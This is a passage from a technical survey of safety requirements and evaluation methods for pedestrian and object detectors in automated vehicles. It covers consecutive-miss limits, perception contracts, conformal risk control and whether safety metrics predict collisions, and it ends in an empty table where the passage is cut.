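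Pai also requires that the share of misses in each window of 12 images not exceed 0.187, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. This allows at most two misses per window. Taken literally, the limit is too strict, because a detector with independent misses at exactly the permitted rate of 0.1 would have three or more misses in 11% of windows, and the system can tolerate six.

### When the misses come together

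The formula assumes that misses are independent, but they aren't, because successive images of a sign are so similar. The table shows the effect for a detector that misses the sign in 10% of all images.

| How the misses are distributed | Approaches on which the system fails | Compared with the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.005% | a quarter |
| One sign in 100 missed in every image, the rest independent | 1% | 50 times |
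| One sign in ten missed in every image, the others never | 10% | 500 times |

All three detectors have a recall of 0.9, so they meet the requirement for single images. The objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴ allows one failure in 5,000 approaches. If a detector missed one sign in 5,000 throughout the approach, perhaps because of faded paint, that sign alone would account for all the failures allowed, but it would add only 0.02 percentage points to the average miss rate.

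Pai relies on later tests with realistic image sequences to account for the dependence between images. This works only if those tests include the requirement for a whole approach, because a detector that passes the single-image requirement can still fail on one approach in ten.

Testing whole approaches takes many more images than checking the single-image rate. To show a failure rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. Each approach contains 12 images, so that is 180,000 images. Pai calculates that checking the single-image rate takes 26,393 independent images. Engineers couldn't get these from 2,200 approaches, because the images within each approach are related.

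Pedestrian detection has the same problem, because the poses and obstructions that cause misses can last for seconds. A detector may miss someone waiting at the kerb in every frame until they start to walk.

### Requirements for a pedestrian braking system

Road-vehicle safety cases usually start with a list of limits for the detector. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, by Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, gives a typical list for pedestrian recognition, with limits on missed detections per frame, phantom detections per frame and position error. The list uses placeholders instead of numbers, such as "FN%" for the permitted misses.

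*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* fills in the numbers. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. Radar first reports an object that the vehicle would reach in less than four seconds, and a camera-based detector then decides whether it is a pedestrian. These are the main limits for the detector, apart from the position limit of 50 cm:

| Property | Limit | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying pedestrians | 93% | within 80 m |
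| Miss rate | at most 7% | within 50 m |
| False positives per image | at most 0.1% | within 80 m |
| Misses in sequences of five images | at most one miss, in 99% of sequences | within 80 m |
| Speed | at least ten images a second | |

The limit on sequences restricts runs of misses, and it is stricter than the miss rate suggests. If misses were independent, a detector with a miss rate of 7% would miss the pedestrian at least twice in 4.2% of sequences, but the limit is 1%. The detector would need a miss rate of about 3.3% to meet that limit. A detector that missed the pedestrian in exactly every fifth image would have a miss rate of 20% and still meet the limit on sequences, though it would fail the limit on misses.

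However, there is no limit on what happens in the remaining 1% of sequences. They could all show the same kind of pedestrian, whom the detector misses in every frame.

In SMIRK, a single accepted detection triggers full braking, so the detector needs to detect a pedestrian only once, if it does so early enough. At SMIRK's maximum speed of 70 km/h, a pedestrian four seconds away is 78 m ahead. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 27 m to stop, which leaves time for about 26 images before it has to brake. If the detector had a 7% chance of missing the pedestrian in each image, independently of the others, the chance of missing all 26 times would be practically zero. Almost any collision caused by missed detections would therefore involve someone the detector misses persistently, and an average miss rate is little help in estimating how many such people there are.

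Braking after a single detection also makes the system more sensitive to false detections. Suppose the radar reports a traffic cone on a collision course for two seconds, during which the detector processes 20 images. If the detector has a 0.1% chance of mistaking the cone for a pedestrian in each image, the chance of at least one false detection is about 2%. SMIRK therefore includes a second network that rejects images unlike those in the training data. Its developers consider needless braking especially hard for drivers to control, because a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system missed but can do nothing about sudden braking.

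The developers took most of these limits from earlier examples rather than deriving them from an acceptable number of collisions. The 93%, for instance, comes from an example in a published guide to safety cases, and the developers then checked in simulation that it suited SMIRK. They claim that their evidence is sufficient for the detector, but only in very easy conditions: clear daytime weather, an empty country road and at most one pedestrian. They also warn that simulation is a particularly weak source of images without pedestrians, which are needed to measure phantoms. A miss rate of 7% may be tolerable when a driver is watching the road, but that justification doesn't apply to a vehicle without a driver.

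### Perception contracts

The limits so far apply to the detector, and engineers have to argue separately that the vehicle will be safe if the detector meets them. A perception contract takes the controller into account by specifying, for every true state of the world, the set of detector outputs with which the controller will keep the vehicle safe. Any output in that set is acceptable, even if it is inaccurate.

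Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define this in terms of a set R of safe states from which the vehicle can remain safe. Let x be the true state, e the environment (such as fog), h(x, e) the detector's output, g the controller and f the rule that gives the vehicle's next state. A contract M assigns a set of outputs M(x) to each state x in R and has to satisfy two conditions:

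- Conformance: h(x, e) is in M(x) for every environment e that the contract covers.
- Correctness: for every output y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) is also in R.

If both hold, a vehicle that starts in R never leaves it, because each step begins in R and correctness keeps the next state there.

A contract handles consecutive misses without counting frames. If a person is 40 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, an empty detection list is in M(x), because the vehicle can drive on for another tenth of a second and still stop in time. Each further miss brings the vehicle closer to the edge of R. Once driving on for another tenth of a second would leave too little room to stop, M(x) contains only outputs that make the controller brake.

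In the crossing scene, the vehicle needs 11.3 m to stop and P1 is 12 m away. If it drove on for another frame, it would have only 11 m left, so X's list is outside the contract. Y's list is inside it, provided the controller would not yet respond to the three people on the far pavement.

### Using a contract while driving

Evaluators can check conformance on labelled data, but a moving vehicle doesn't know the true state. Miao and colleagues therefore turn the contract round. For an output y, they consider every true state that could have produced it:

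M⁻¹(y) = { x : y is in M(x) }

The controller then treats the most dangerous of these states in R as the real one. In fog, for example, an estimated distance of 30 m to the car ahead might be compatible with any true distance from 22 to 35 m, so the controller would use 22 m. The vehicle stays safe if the detector conforms to the contract and the software ranks the states correctly by danger.

In practice, they learned M⁻¹ by training a neural network on 5,000 pairs of true states and detector outputs, collected in three hours of simulated driving. The network produces a range of possible states for each output. On held-out data, this range contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

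The method was tested on a simulated cruise control system that follows one vehicle and stays in its lane. The 54 scenarios combined three controllers, three stretches of road and six kinds of weather. With perfect information, all 54 ended safely. With the vision networks, only the nine in clear weather did, and in the other 45 the vehicle hit the one ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, or 73%, and increased the average time to finish by 2.8%. In the logs of the 12 that remained unsafe, the true state had at some point been outside the range.

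With the same detector and correction, the number of unsafe scenarios made safe varied by controller: all 15 with one, 12 with another and 6 with the third. A conformance rate of 91.2% is therefore not enough to predict whether a vehicle will be safe, because safety also depends on whether the errors occur in states from which its controller can still recover.

The guarantee requires conformance at every step, so 91.2% falls far short. At ten frames a second, that rate would mean almost one violation a second on average. Most of these violations must have been harmless, or the correction would not have prevented failures in so many scenarios. The tests also used the same three stretches of road as the training data, so they provide little evidence of performance on new roads.

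### A contract for several pedestrians

These experiments involved one vehicle ahead and no pedestrians. The state was a fixed list of quantities, such as the distance to that vehicle and the distance from the centre of the lane. A street can contain any number of people, and a detector can report any number of boxes, so a contract for pedestrians would have to compare two lists of different lengths.

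One option is to require only that the detector covers everyone the vehicle must react to now:

M(x) = { D : every person in the vehicle's path and close to its stopping distance lies inside some box in D }

Here D is the detector's list. This version does not require matching boxes to people. It allows one box around two people standing side by side, duplicate boxes, and missed people on the far pavement. Like any rule that checks only coverage, it needs a second rule against oversized boxes. "In the vehicle's path" has to include anyone who could step into the path before the vehicle could stop, which again raises the difficult question of how far a child might run.

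The contract also has to fit how the controller responds to several people. If the controller only brakes, an extra person on the list never makes it brake less, so engineers can check the contract for each person separately. If the controller also steers, it might swerve around a detected person and hit one the detector missed, so engineers have to check combinations of people. Each person adds four quantities to the state, for position and velocity in two dimensions, so five people add 20.

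Missed people pose a more basic problem for the correction that Miao and colleagues use. If a detector sometimes misses a person 12 m ahead, someone could be standing there even when its list of detections is empty. A controller that always assumes the most dangerous possibility would then brake whenever the road looked empty. To avoid this, the contract would have to cover several frames or sensors at once, so that an empty list counts as evidence of a clear road only after the detector has had enough independent chances to find someone. Setting that threshold again requires knowing how often the detector misses the same person repeatedly.

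### Requirements in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, chiefly □ ("always") and ◇ ("at some point"). A limit on runs of misses could read

□ ( close(p) → ◇[0,2] reported(p) )

In words, whenever person p is close, the detector reports them in the same frame or one of the next two. This rules out three misses in a row. A similar formula can address the constant reclassification in the Tempe crash:

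□ ( switch(p) → □[1,10] ¬switch(p) )

The term switch(p) means that the class assigned to p has just changed, and the formula forbids another change in the next ten frames. A detector that labels a pedestrian as a vehicle in every frame would satisfy the formula, so it must be paired with a requirement that the class be correct.

Salay and colleagues mention linear temporal logic, which can specify the order of events as an average cannot, as one possible notation for their dangerous patterns, but they don't commit to it. The table applies four requirements to two imaginary detectors, each tested on 100 frames of one pedestrian. Detector A misses the pedestrian in every fifth frame, while detector B misses ten frames in a row and finds the pedestrian in the other 90.

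| Requirement | A (20% missed) | B (10% missed) |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of at most 10% | fails | passes |
| At most one miss in 99% of five-frame sequences | passes | fails |
| At least six detections in every 12 frames | passes | fails |
| Never three misses in a row | passes | fails |

B has the better average, but its gap lasts one second at ten frames per second, long enough for a vehicle to travel 10 m at the speed in the crossing scene. A never loses the pedestrian for more than one frame.

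A formula in temporal logic is normally true or false for a whole recording, so a single violation in a million frames makes it false. For a statistical requirement, an evaluator can calculate the share of approaches on which the formula holds. Some versions of temporal logic also measure the margin by which it holds, for example how many frames before the deadline the detector reported the person. To check any such formula, the evaluator needs video whose labels identify each person from frame to frame, not just labels for separate images.

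Unlike a contract, the formula doesn't include the controller, so an evaluator can check it on recorded video without running the vehicle's software and use it to compare detectors from different suppliers. But someone has to choose the numbers, and the logic doesn't provide a way to do that. A limit of two consecutive misses is needlessly strict for a person who becomes visible at 40 m and too lenient for a child 13 m away. Engineers can make the limit depend on speed and distance, using the formula at the start of this section or a braking analysis like the one for the stopped car. The requirement then depends on the vehicle's brakes and reaction time, so engineers have to revise it if either changes.

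## Can the share of missed people be bounded in advance?

A requirement such as "miss at most 5% of pedestrians" doesn't tell engineers which confidence threshold to use. If they pick the highest threshold at which the detector misses at most 5% in labelled images, it might still miss more in new ones. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead sets the threshold so that the average share of people missed in new images is at most the target, provided the new images resemble the labelled ones. Engineers can apply it to any detector without retraining.

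### Choosing the threshold

The engineers first choose a loss, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad the output is for one image. An obvious choice is the share of people missed. In the crossing scene, X's loss is then 0.2 and Y's is 0.6.

They then run the detector on n labelled images that it has not seen in training, called calibration images, and calculate the average loss R(c) at each confidence threshold c. The rule, which Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, apply to nodules in lung scans, is to take the highest threshold for which

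n/(n+1) · R(c) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

where α is the target. With 999 images and a target of 5%, this becomes 0.999 · R(c) + 0.001 ≤ 0.05, so the average loss on the calibration images can be at most 4.905%. The table gives invented results for such a test.

| Confidence threshold | Average share missed | Corrected average | Within the 5% target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 7.20% | 7.29% | no |
| 0.30 | 4.95% | 5.05% | no |
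| 0.29 | 4.88% | 4.98% | yes |
| 0.20 | 3.10% | 3.20% | yes |

Of these four thresholds, the engineers would use 0.29. At 0.30 the detector also missed less than 5% of the people in the calibration images, but the margin was too small.

To see why the correction works, suppose the engineers also had labels for one new image, for a total of 1,000. They could then choose the highest threshold at which the average loss over all 1,000 is at most 5%. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any one of the 1,000, so its expected loss at that threshold is also at most 5%. In practice they don't know its loss, so the rule uses the worst possible value, 1, which can only lower the threshold.

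The last step requires that the loss never rise as the threshold falls. The share of people missed normally meets this condition, because a lower threshold only adds boxes to the list. Precision may rise or fall, depending on whether the added boxes are real people or false detections, so conformal risk control bounds misses but not false alarms.

The rule also sets a minimum number of calibration images. Since 1/(n+1) alone must not exceed α, a 5% target needs at least 19 images, and with exactly 19 the detector must not miss anyone in them. A target of one in a million needs at least 999,999.

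### The people who never get a box

Some conformal methods calibrate how much to enlarge each box rather than the confidence threshold. They replace a fixed margin with one chosen so that the enlarged boxes cover a stated share of objects. Deciding which objects to count toward that share is difficult.

Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, tested two approaches on railway signals. They collected 3,414 images from videos of 41 French railway lines and ran three pretrained detectors at a fixed confidence threshold of 0.3.

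First they counted only signals that the detector had found, and chose the margin so that about 90% of those would lie entirely inside their enlarged boxes. YOLOv5m needed the smallest margin, 35% per side compared with 53% for DiffusionDet, because it reported few boxes and those were accurate. But it was the weakest detector of the three, with an average precision of 0.23 compared with 0.45 for DiffusionDet.

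A detector that finds 40% of the people and fully covers 90% of those fully covers only 36% of everyone present. In the crossing scene, this method would give both X and Y a perfect result, because every box they report fits its person well.

When Andéol and colleagues counted every labelled signal, the ranking reversed. They required the enlarged boxes to leave, on average, at most 10% of the signals in an image uncovered. No margin was large enough for YOLOv5m or DETR, the third detector, to meet this target. If a detector reports no box in an image that contains a signal, there is nothing to enlarge, so the loss for that image stays at 1. DiffusionDet met the target with boxes whose sides were 2.5 to 3.2 times their original length. YOLOv5m also met it after further training on railway images, but its boxes had to be 13 to 14 times as large. Margins that large cover a missed signal by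 stretching the box around another object across the image.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) conclude in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that a guarantee about matched detections does not cover missed objects. To cover them, engineers have to calibrate the confidence threshold so that the detector reports more boxes when it would otherwise miss too many objects.

Even then, the calibration images need to contain the difficult objects. The railway researchers selected their video frames by running a pretrained detector with a low threshold, then labelled every signal in the frames where it detected something. Frames where it detected nothing were left out, so the miss rates are probably too low.

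### Threshold first, then box size and class

Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, calibrate the threshold, the box margin and the class labels together. Their method, SeqCRC, works in two steps on the same calibration images:

1. It sets the confidence threshold, which determines how many boxes remain.
2. With those boxes, it sets the margin to add to each one and, separately, how many possible classes to list for it (for example "pedestrian or cyclist").

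Using the same images twice would break the argument that the new image is interchangeable with the others. SeqCRC therefore calculates two thresholds in the first step. The vehicle uses the lower one, which includes the correction for the new image. The second step uses the higher one, which omits the correction and so keeps slightly fewer boxes. Margins large enough for the shorter list are then large enough for the longer one.

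Matching also complicates the second step. SeqCRC pairs each labelled object with the nearest box, and lowering the threshold adds boxes that can worsen the pairing and raise the loss. SeqCRC replaces such a loss with a slightly higher one that never rises as the threshold falls. This preserves the guarantee but makes the boxes larger.

The first step is weak for pedestrian detection because its main losses compare only the number of boxes with the number of objects. X reports four boxes for five people, so its loss is 0.2. If X also reported a phantom in a hedge, the loss would drop to zero, although X would still miss P1. Location matters only in the second step, where the box paired with P1 might have to stretch a long way to cover him.

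Andéol and colleagues tested SeqCRC on 5,000 COCO images, half for calibration and half for testing. They set target losses of 2% for the number of boxes, 5% for location and 5% for class, which gives a 10% target for location and class combined. With the detector DETR-50, the measured losses were 1.8 to 1.9% for the number of boxes, 4.5 to 5.1% for location and 5.1% for class. The small excesses could be due to chance, because the guarantee applies to the average over many possible calibration sets.

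Meeting the targets took 19 boxes per image with the more lenient count loss and 26 with the stricter one. The boxes' usefulness depended on the rule for pairing them with objects.

| Rule for pairing boxes with objects | Average box size (1 = original side length) | Average number of classes listed per box |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin needed to cover the object | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| Highest probability for the correct class | 15.2 | 1.04 |
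| A mixture of these | 1.40 | 8.7 |
| Overlap, adjusted for the gap between boxes | 29.1 | 46.8 |

Every row meets the same targets, but some of the outputs are useless to a planner. A pedestrian-only detector could skip the class step and use the first rule, but an automated vehicle usually needs to distinguish pedestrians from vehicles.

Meeting the bound is little evidence of a detector's quality, as a failed reproduction illustrates. Taylor and colleagues ran the published SeqCRC code with the detector YOLOv8x and got nearly the same number of boxes as the original study, but the boxes were much smaller. In one configuration their average size was 1.24 instead of 4.54. They traced the difference to a probable fault in the code that misplaces boxes when several images are processed at once. With batches of eight, the detector's average precision fell from 45.1% to 10.7%, and in a smaller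 test the box size rose to 4.70. They repeated only one configuration, with 600 images, so the diagnosis isn't certain. If they are right, the original experiment met its location target despite badly misplaced boxes, because the calibration enlarged them until they covered enough.

### The cost in false alarms

The rule doesn't limit how many false detections a lower threshold adds. Taylor and colleagues measured how many false detections a vehicle would have to accept in different weather. They kept YOLOv8x unchanged and defined the loss as the share of vehicles, two-wheelers and people missed in each image. An object counted as missed unless a detection overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.5. They set a loose target of 20%.

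DAWN is a collection of about 1,000 traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. A detector with a single threshold for all conditions missed 25.1% of objects per image in fog, and its miss rate there exceeded the target in 98% of 200 random splits into calibration and test images. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, the miss rate was between 18.8% and 19.4% in every condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

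On BDD100K, a larger collection of driving images, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of people at night, above the 20% target. Calibrating on night images brought the miss rate back to the target but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. At ten images a second, the higher figure means more than a thousand false alarms a second, too many for a vehicle to drive with.

The detector also missed 11% to 18% of the objects, even at a confidence threshold of 0.001. Engineers can meet a target below the share missed at that threshold only by improving the detector or adding another sensor.

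Using separate thresholds requires detecting the weather, and the researchers tried and failed to recognise fog from the camera image alone. A vehicle that can't detect the weather could always use the lowest threshold. The loss never rises as the threshold falls, so this would meet the target in every condition, but it would cause needless false alarms in good weather.

Taylor and colleagues propose letting the user set the price instead. The user states how many false alarms, λ, are worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box has a probability p of being a real object, keeping it costs an expected 1 − p false alarms, and dropping it costs an expected λp. The software should therefore keep the box if

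p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

With λ = 9, the rule keeps every box that has at least a 10% chance of being real. This requires accurate probabilities, which the researchers estimate with a separate model trained on 21,831 driving images. In fog, the estimates were too low. Among boxes with estimates near a 9.1% cutoff, 17% were real. The rule also gives no bound on misses. The researchers plan to add one by applying conformal risk control to λ but haven't yet.

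### The same target with different labels

The trade-off also depends on what the annotators counted as an object. Hulsman and colleagues calibrated a detector of lung nodules on CT scans that four radiologists had each examined. Of the 2,669 marks that at least one radiologist considered a nodule of 3 mm or more, all four agreed on only 928. The researchers made four sets of labels, according to how many radiologists had to agree, and used the same target for each set, which was to miss at most 10% of nodules per scan.

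| Radiologists who had to agree | Nodules found at a fixed threshold of 0.5 | Nodules found after calibration | False alarms per scan after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 71.3% | 90.7% | 118 |
| at least 2 | 83.4% | 90.7% | 14.2 |
| at least 3 | 90.3% | 91.4% | 2.25 |
| all 4 | 90.6% | 91.4% | 2.75 |

The detector was trained on nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, so it was poor at recognizing more doubtful ones. Calibration still met the target for those nodules, but with 118 false alarms in a scan, which is more than a radiologist would want to check.

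(The last two rows are a little above 90% partly because the sets were small. Only about 41 scans were available for calibration in the last one, so the correction for the new scan lowered the permitted average loss from 10% to 7.8%.)

Annotators face similar choices with pedestrians who are mostly hidden or only a few pixels tall. If they label all of them, meeting a 5% target may cause far more false alarms than anyone can accept. If they leave them out, the target can be met with few false alarms, but it no longer covers a child whose head is just visible above a parked car. Anyone who publishes a bound on missed people therefore needs to publish the labelling rules with it.

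### An alarm for the whole image

A fire alarm only has to go off, not find every flame. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) calibrates the decision to raise an alarm, using 4,306 test images from D-Fire, a public collection of fire and smoke images. In the simplest version, an image's score is the confidence of its most confident box, and the system raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold t.

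To set t, Sandireddy takes n calibration images that contain fire or smoke, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and uses the score in position

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 999 images and a target of 5%, k is 50. If no scores are tied, the 49 images below that position get no alarm, and 49 out of 999 is 4.905%. This is the same figure as before, because the method is conformal risk control with a loss that is 1 for a missed image and 0 otherwise.

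Without calibration, at a threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and another missed 8.4%. With calibration, both met targets of missing at most 10%, 5% and 1% on average. At the 5% target, 1.2–3.0% of the images without fire or smoke set off a false alarm. At the 1% target, this rose to 6.7–21.9%, because some fires and smoke plumes got no box even at a confidence of 0.001. The highest rate came from a version that ignored very small boxes, which were sometimes the only sign of a distant fire.

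These results are much better than the weather study's, but the task is easier. An alarm is correct if the detector reports anything with enough confidence, even if it misses a second fire or puts the box in the wrong place. In the crossing scene, X and Y would both succeed, since each reports at least one person. That would be enough for a machine that stops whenever anyone is in view. A vehicle that has to drive past people on the pavement can't stop for all of them, so it must detect P1 in particular.

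### What the average leaves out

The bound on missed people is an average over images, so a detector can meet it while regularly missing one kind of person. If people in the vehicle's lane make up 1% of the people in a typical image, a detector could miss all of them and still meet a 5% target. A mild form of this occurred in the fire study, where the target was to detect 95% of images. The two detectors found over 99% of images with both fire and smoke, but only 91.8% and 91.4% of images with smoke alone. Smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so the smoke-only images may matter most.

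SeqCRC and the railway study also give an image without objects a loss of zero. If nine images in ten contain nobody, a 5% target over all images allows the detector to miss half the people in the rest. Sandireddy avoids this by calibrating only on images that contain fire or smoke, and engineers can do the same with images that contain people.

They can also calibrate separately for groups, such as children or people within the stopping distance, and then use the lowest threshold that any group requires. Each group needs enough calibration images of its own. But Andéol and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, no method of this kind can give a guarantee for each particular image, so there is no guarantee for P1 in this frame.

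The average also runs over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can lead to a threshold that makes the detector miss more than the target allows for as long as it is in use. In the fire study, the standard deviation of the detection rate across random splits was about one percentage point. Related methods guarantee the target with high probability, say for 95% of calibration sets, but Hulsman and colleagues point out that these methods need more data or produce more false alarms.

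All of this assumes that the images on the road resemble the calibration images. The failures in fog and at night occurred when they didn't. Because successive video frames are so alike, engineers would do better to calibrate on whole encounters with pedestrians than on single frames, with each encounter taken from a different place and time.

### Weighting the loss by danger

The plain share of missed people gives X a lower loss than Y, although X missed the person in the lane. The method doesn't require this loss, so engineers can use one minus the danger-weighted recall instead. This loss always lies between 0 and 1. It also never rises as the threshold falls, provided that the weights come from the labels and that added boxes don't undo earlier matches. The guarantee therefore holds for it too. With the earlier weights for the crossing scene (0.70 for P1 and 0.05 for each person on the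 far pavement), X's loss is 0.70 and Y's is 0.15.

The engineers would get a bound on the average weighted share of people missed, not on dangerous misses. With a target of 5%, the detector could make X's error in one image out of 14 and still meet the target if it missed nobody in the others. Weighted recall also divides by the total weight, so when only one person is in view, missing them gives a loss of 1 whether they are in the lane or far away on the pavement.

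The largest weight among the people missed would be a better loss. It meets the same conditions and gives 0.70 for X and 0.05 for Y, and missing a lone person far away can never add more than that person's small weight. Engineers could also set the loss to 1 if the detector misses anyone above a fixed level of danger, and to 0 otherwise. If they calibrate only on images that contain such a person, they get a bound on the probability of a critical miss in a new image of that kind, which is much closer to what a safety case needs.

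The guarantee also takes a lot of data to demonstrate. Pai's objective for runway signs allows one failure in 5,000 approaches. Applying that rate to encounters with pedestrians would require at least 4,999 calibration encounters without a critical failure. This is fewer than the 15,000 approaches needed to show the same rate with 95% confidence, but only because the guarantee holds on average, which is a weaker claim.

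Losses based on what the vehicle does, such as regret, don't fit the method because they can rise as the threshold falls. For example, a lower threshold can add a phantom that makes the vehicle brake hard. Hulsman and colleagues mention a related method, Learn Then Test, that allows for such losses but needs more calibration data.

None of the five studies calibrated a detector with a danger-weighted loss, so we don't know how many false alarms this would cause. It might cause fewer than bounding plain misses, because people close to the vehicle are usually easier to detect. The exceptions are people like the child stepping out from behind a van, who may be hidden until the last moment.

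## Do the safety metrics predict collisions better than the standard scores?

A safety metric is useful for choosing a detector if vehicles crash less often when they use detectors that score better on it. To test this, researchers need several detectors, a score for each, and a count of collisions from closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle acts on what the detector reports. In two such simulation studies, a safety-oriented score tracked collisions more closely than average precision (AP) did. But AP also tracked them fairly well, and the studies are too small to show how large the difference is.

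Many proposals for new metrics offer weaker evidence, namely a scene in which the detector misses something dangerous and the new score falls while the standard one stays high. Gamerdinger and colleagues, for example, use a junction scene. They write that one could construct any number of such scenes, but also that safety and ordinary performance go together in most scenarios. Such a scene shows that the formula works as intended, but not how often it would change the choice of detector or whether the change would prevent crashes. A critic could just as easily construct scenes in which the metric fails, such as one in which a child runs out from the pavement.

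Scores for single frames may not predict crashes at all. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* points out that a vehicle in a closed-loop test can replan and make up for an error.

### Twelve detectors in a car park

In 2022 Liao and colleagues tested their box-coverage metric, USC, in the driving simulator Prescan. An automated vehicle drives from a drop-off zone to a parking space, and a pedestrian crosses its path. The vehicle brakes fully whenever its detector reports an object within braking range, so whether it hits the pedestrian depends mainly on the detector. The researchers varied the pedestrian, the walking speed, the timing and the lighting, and ran 100 simulations with each of 12 camera-based detectors. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between each score and the collision rate:

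r = Σ (s_i − s̄)(c_i − c̄) / √( Σ (s_i − s̄)² · Σ (c_i − c̄)² )

Here s_i is the score of detector i, c_i is its collision rate, and s̄ and c̄ are the averages. The correlation r is −1 if the collision rate falls in a perfect straight line as the score rises, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The table leaves out the minus sign, as the paper does. The intervals were calculated from the number of detectors using a standard approximation and are not from the paper.

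| Score | Correlation with collision rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.699 | 0.21 to 0.91 |
| nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) | 0.806 | 0.43 to 0.94 |
| Average USC | 0.814 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| Average of NDS and USC | 0.925 | 0.75 to 0.98 |

The intervals overlap a great deal, but this doesn't show that the scores are equally good. All four scores describe the same detectors in the same runs, so they can be compared more precisely than the separate intervals suggest. However, the evidence is weaker than 12 independent detectors would provide, because ten of them were versions of a single network, PGD, after slightly different further training. With 100 runs each, a collision rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, which may be as large as the real differences between those versions.

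USC alone predicted collisions hardly any better than NDS, and the gain came from combining them. Liao and colleagues explain that coverage mattered because the detector found the pedestrian in most runs, but in some runs it missed the pedestrian altogether, which NDS takes into account and USC ignores. Their explanation is plausible, but training for coverage had barely raised PGD's average USC for pedestrians. Every simulated crossing involved a pedestrian, so better coverage of pedestrians probably explains little of the result, unless individual versions differed much more than the averages do.

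In their 2026 paper, Liao and colleagues use these correlations to estimate how many collisions roadside sensors could prevent at a junction with 5.48 collisions a year:

0.8 × (√5.48 / 5) × 7.5 = 2.8 fewer collisions a year

The 0.8 is a rounded correlation from the car park, 5 is an assumed typical spread of detection scores, and 7.5 is the improvement in the score from adding roadside sensors. The square root is the spread of a yearly count that varies by chance. But this chance variation is unrelated to differences between detectors, so the estimate depends on the length of the period counted. Over ten years the junction would have 54.8 collisions, and the same formula gives 8.9 fewer, or 0.9 a year instead of 2.8. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate rests on strong assumptions. A correlation can help rank detectors, but we can't calculate from it how many collisions a better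 score would prevent.

### Sixteen detectors in city traffic

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, compared several metrics, all calculated from the logs of the same closed-loop runs. They trained eight designs of lidar detector and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours, which gave them 16 detectors. Each detector drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km through dense traffic in the simulator CARLA. Every run used the same tracker and the same planner, a neural network called PlanT, and the simulator supplied the lane and the state of the traffic lights.

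| Score | Correlation with number of collisions | Correlation with CARLA's driving score |
|---|---|---|
| AP weighted by inverse distance | 0.955 | below 0.805 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| AP | 0.903 | 0.805 |
| AP adjusted for orientation | 0.894 | 0.742 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Change in the end point of the planned path | 0.653 | 0.703 |

One of the simplest metrics predicted collisions best. It weights each object by one over its distance from the vehicle, without predicting how anyone will move. In the crossing scene, if the people on the far pavement are 45 m away, these weights give X a recall of 0.56 and Y a recall of 0.65, so even this crude adjustment reverses the ranking. Schreier and colleagues think it works because many collisions probably happen when the detector misses someone directly ahead. But the weighting also favours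 defensive vehicles that complete less of the route, which lowers its correlation with the driving score, since that score also counts route completion.

With 16 detectors, the approximate 95% intervals are 0.87 to 0.98 for distance-weighted AP and 0.74 to 0.97 for plain AP. The advantage of distance-weighted AP is plausible but not certain.

The scores in the last two rows, which judge detectors by their effect on planning, predicted collisions less well than AP. Both compare the path that the planner chooses given the true objects with the path it chooses given the detected ones. The vehicle used the same planner, which should have helped them. One likely reason for the poor result is that a distance between paths also penalizes harmless changes. Schreier and colleagues didn't test regret, which avoids this problem, or planning KL-divergence (PKL), so their result is a reason for caution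 about planner-based scores but doesn't rule them all out.

The test was also easier than usual because the scores and the collisions came from the same trips. A developer usually scores a detector on recordings of someone else's trips and hopes that the result carries over to new ones. Studies like this one are rare partly because of the computing time. Scoring one detector from the logs took about four minutes, while driving all the routes with it took three days.

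Other studies have found much weaker links. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compared networks that control the vehicle directly, also in CARLA, and found that their average squared error in predicting an expert's actions was very weakly correlated with how well they drove. Cong and Luong's single-step decision score also did not clearly beat chance at predicting later safety.

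### Strong agreement overall, weak agreement among the best

A high correlation between metrics is easier to get when the detectors differ greatly in quality, because almost any sensible score can separate a bad detector from a good one. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) compares how PKL and mean average precision rank every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. The rank correlation was 0.93 over all entries, but 0.47 among those with a mean average precision above 0.45. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the two metrics disagree on which detector is better for about one pair in nine across all entries, and about one pair in three in the higher-scoring group.

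Developers of real vehicles choose among good detectors, so the lower figure is more relevant to them. Some of the 16 detectors in CARLA were only half trained, and the high correlations found there might also shrink if only the best detectors were included.

Guo and colleagues looked more closely at three entries: MonoDIS, which uses a camera, and MEGVII and Noah, which use lidar. Each cell gives the median PKL (lower is better), followed by the mean average precision (higher is better).

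| Frames | MonoDIS | MEGVII | Noah |
|---|---|---|---|
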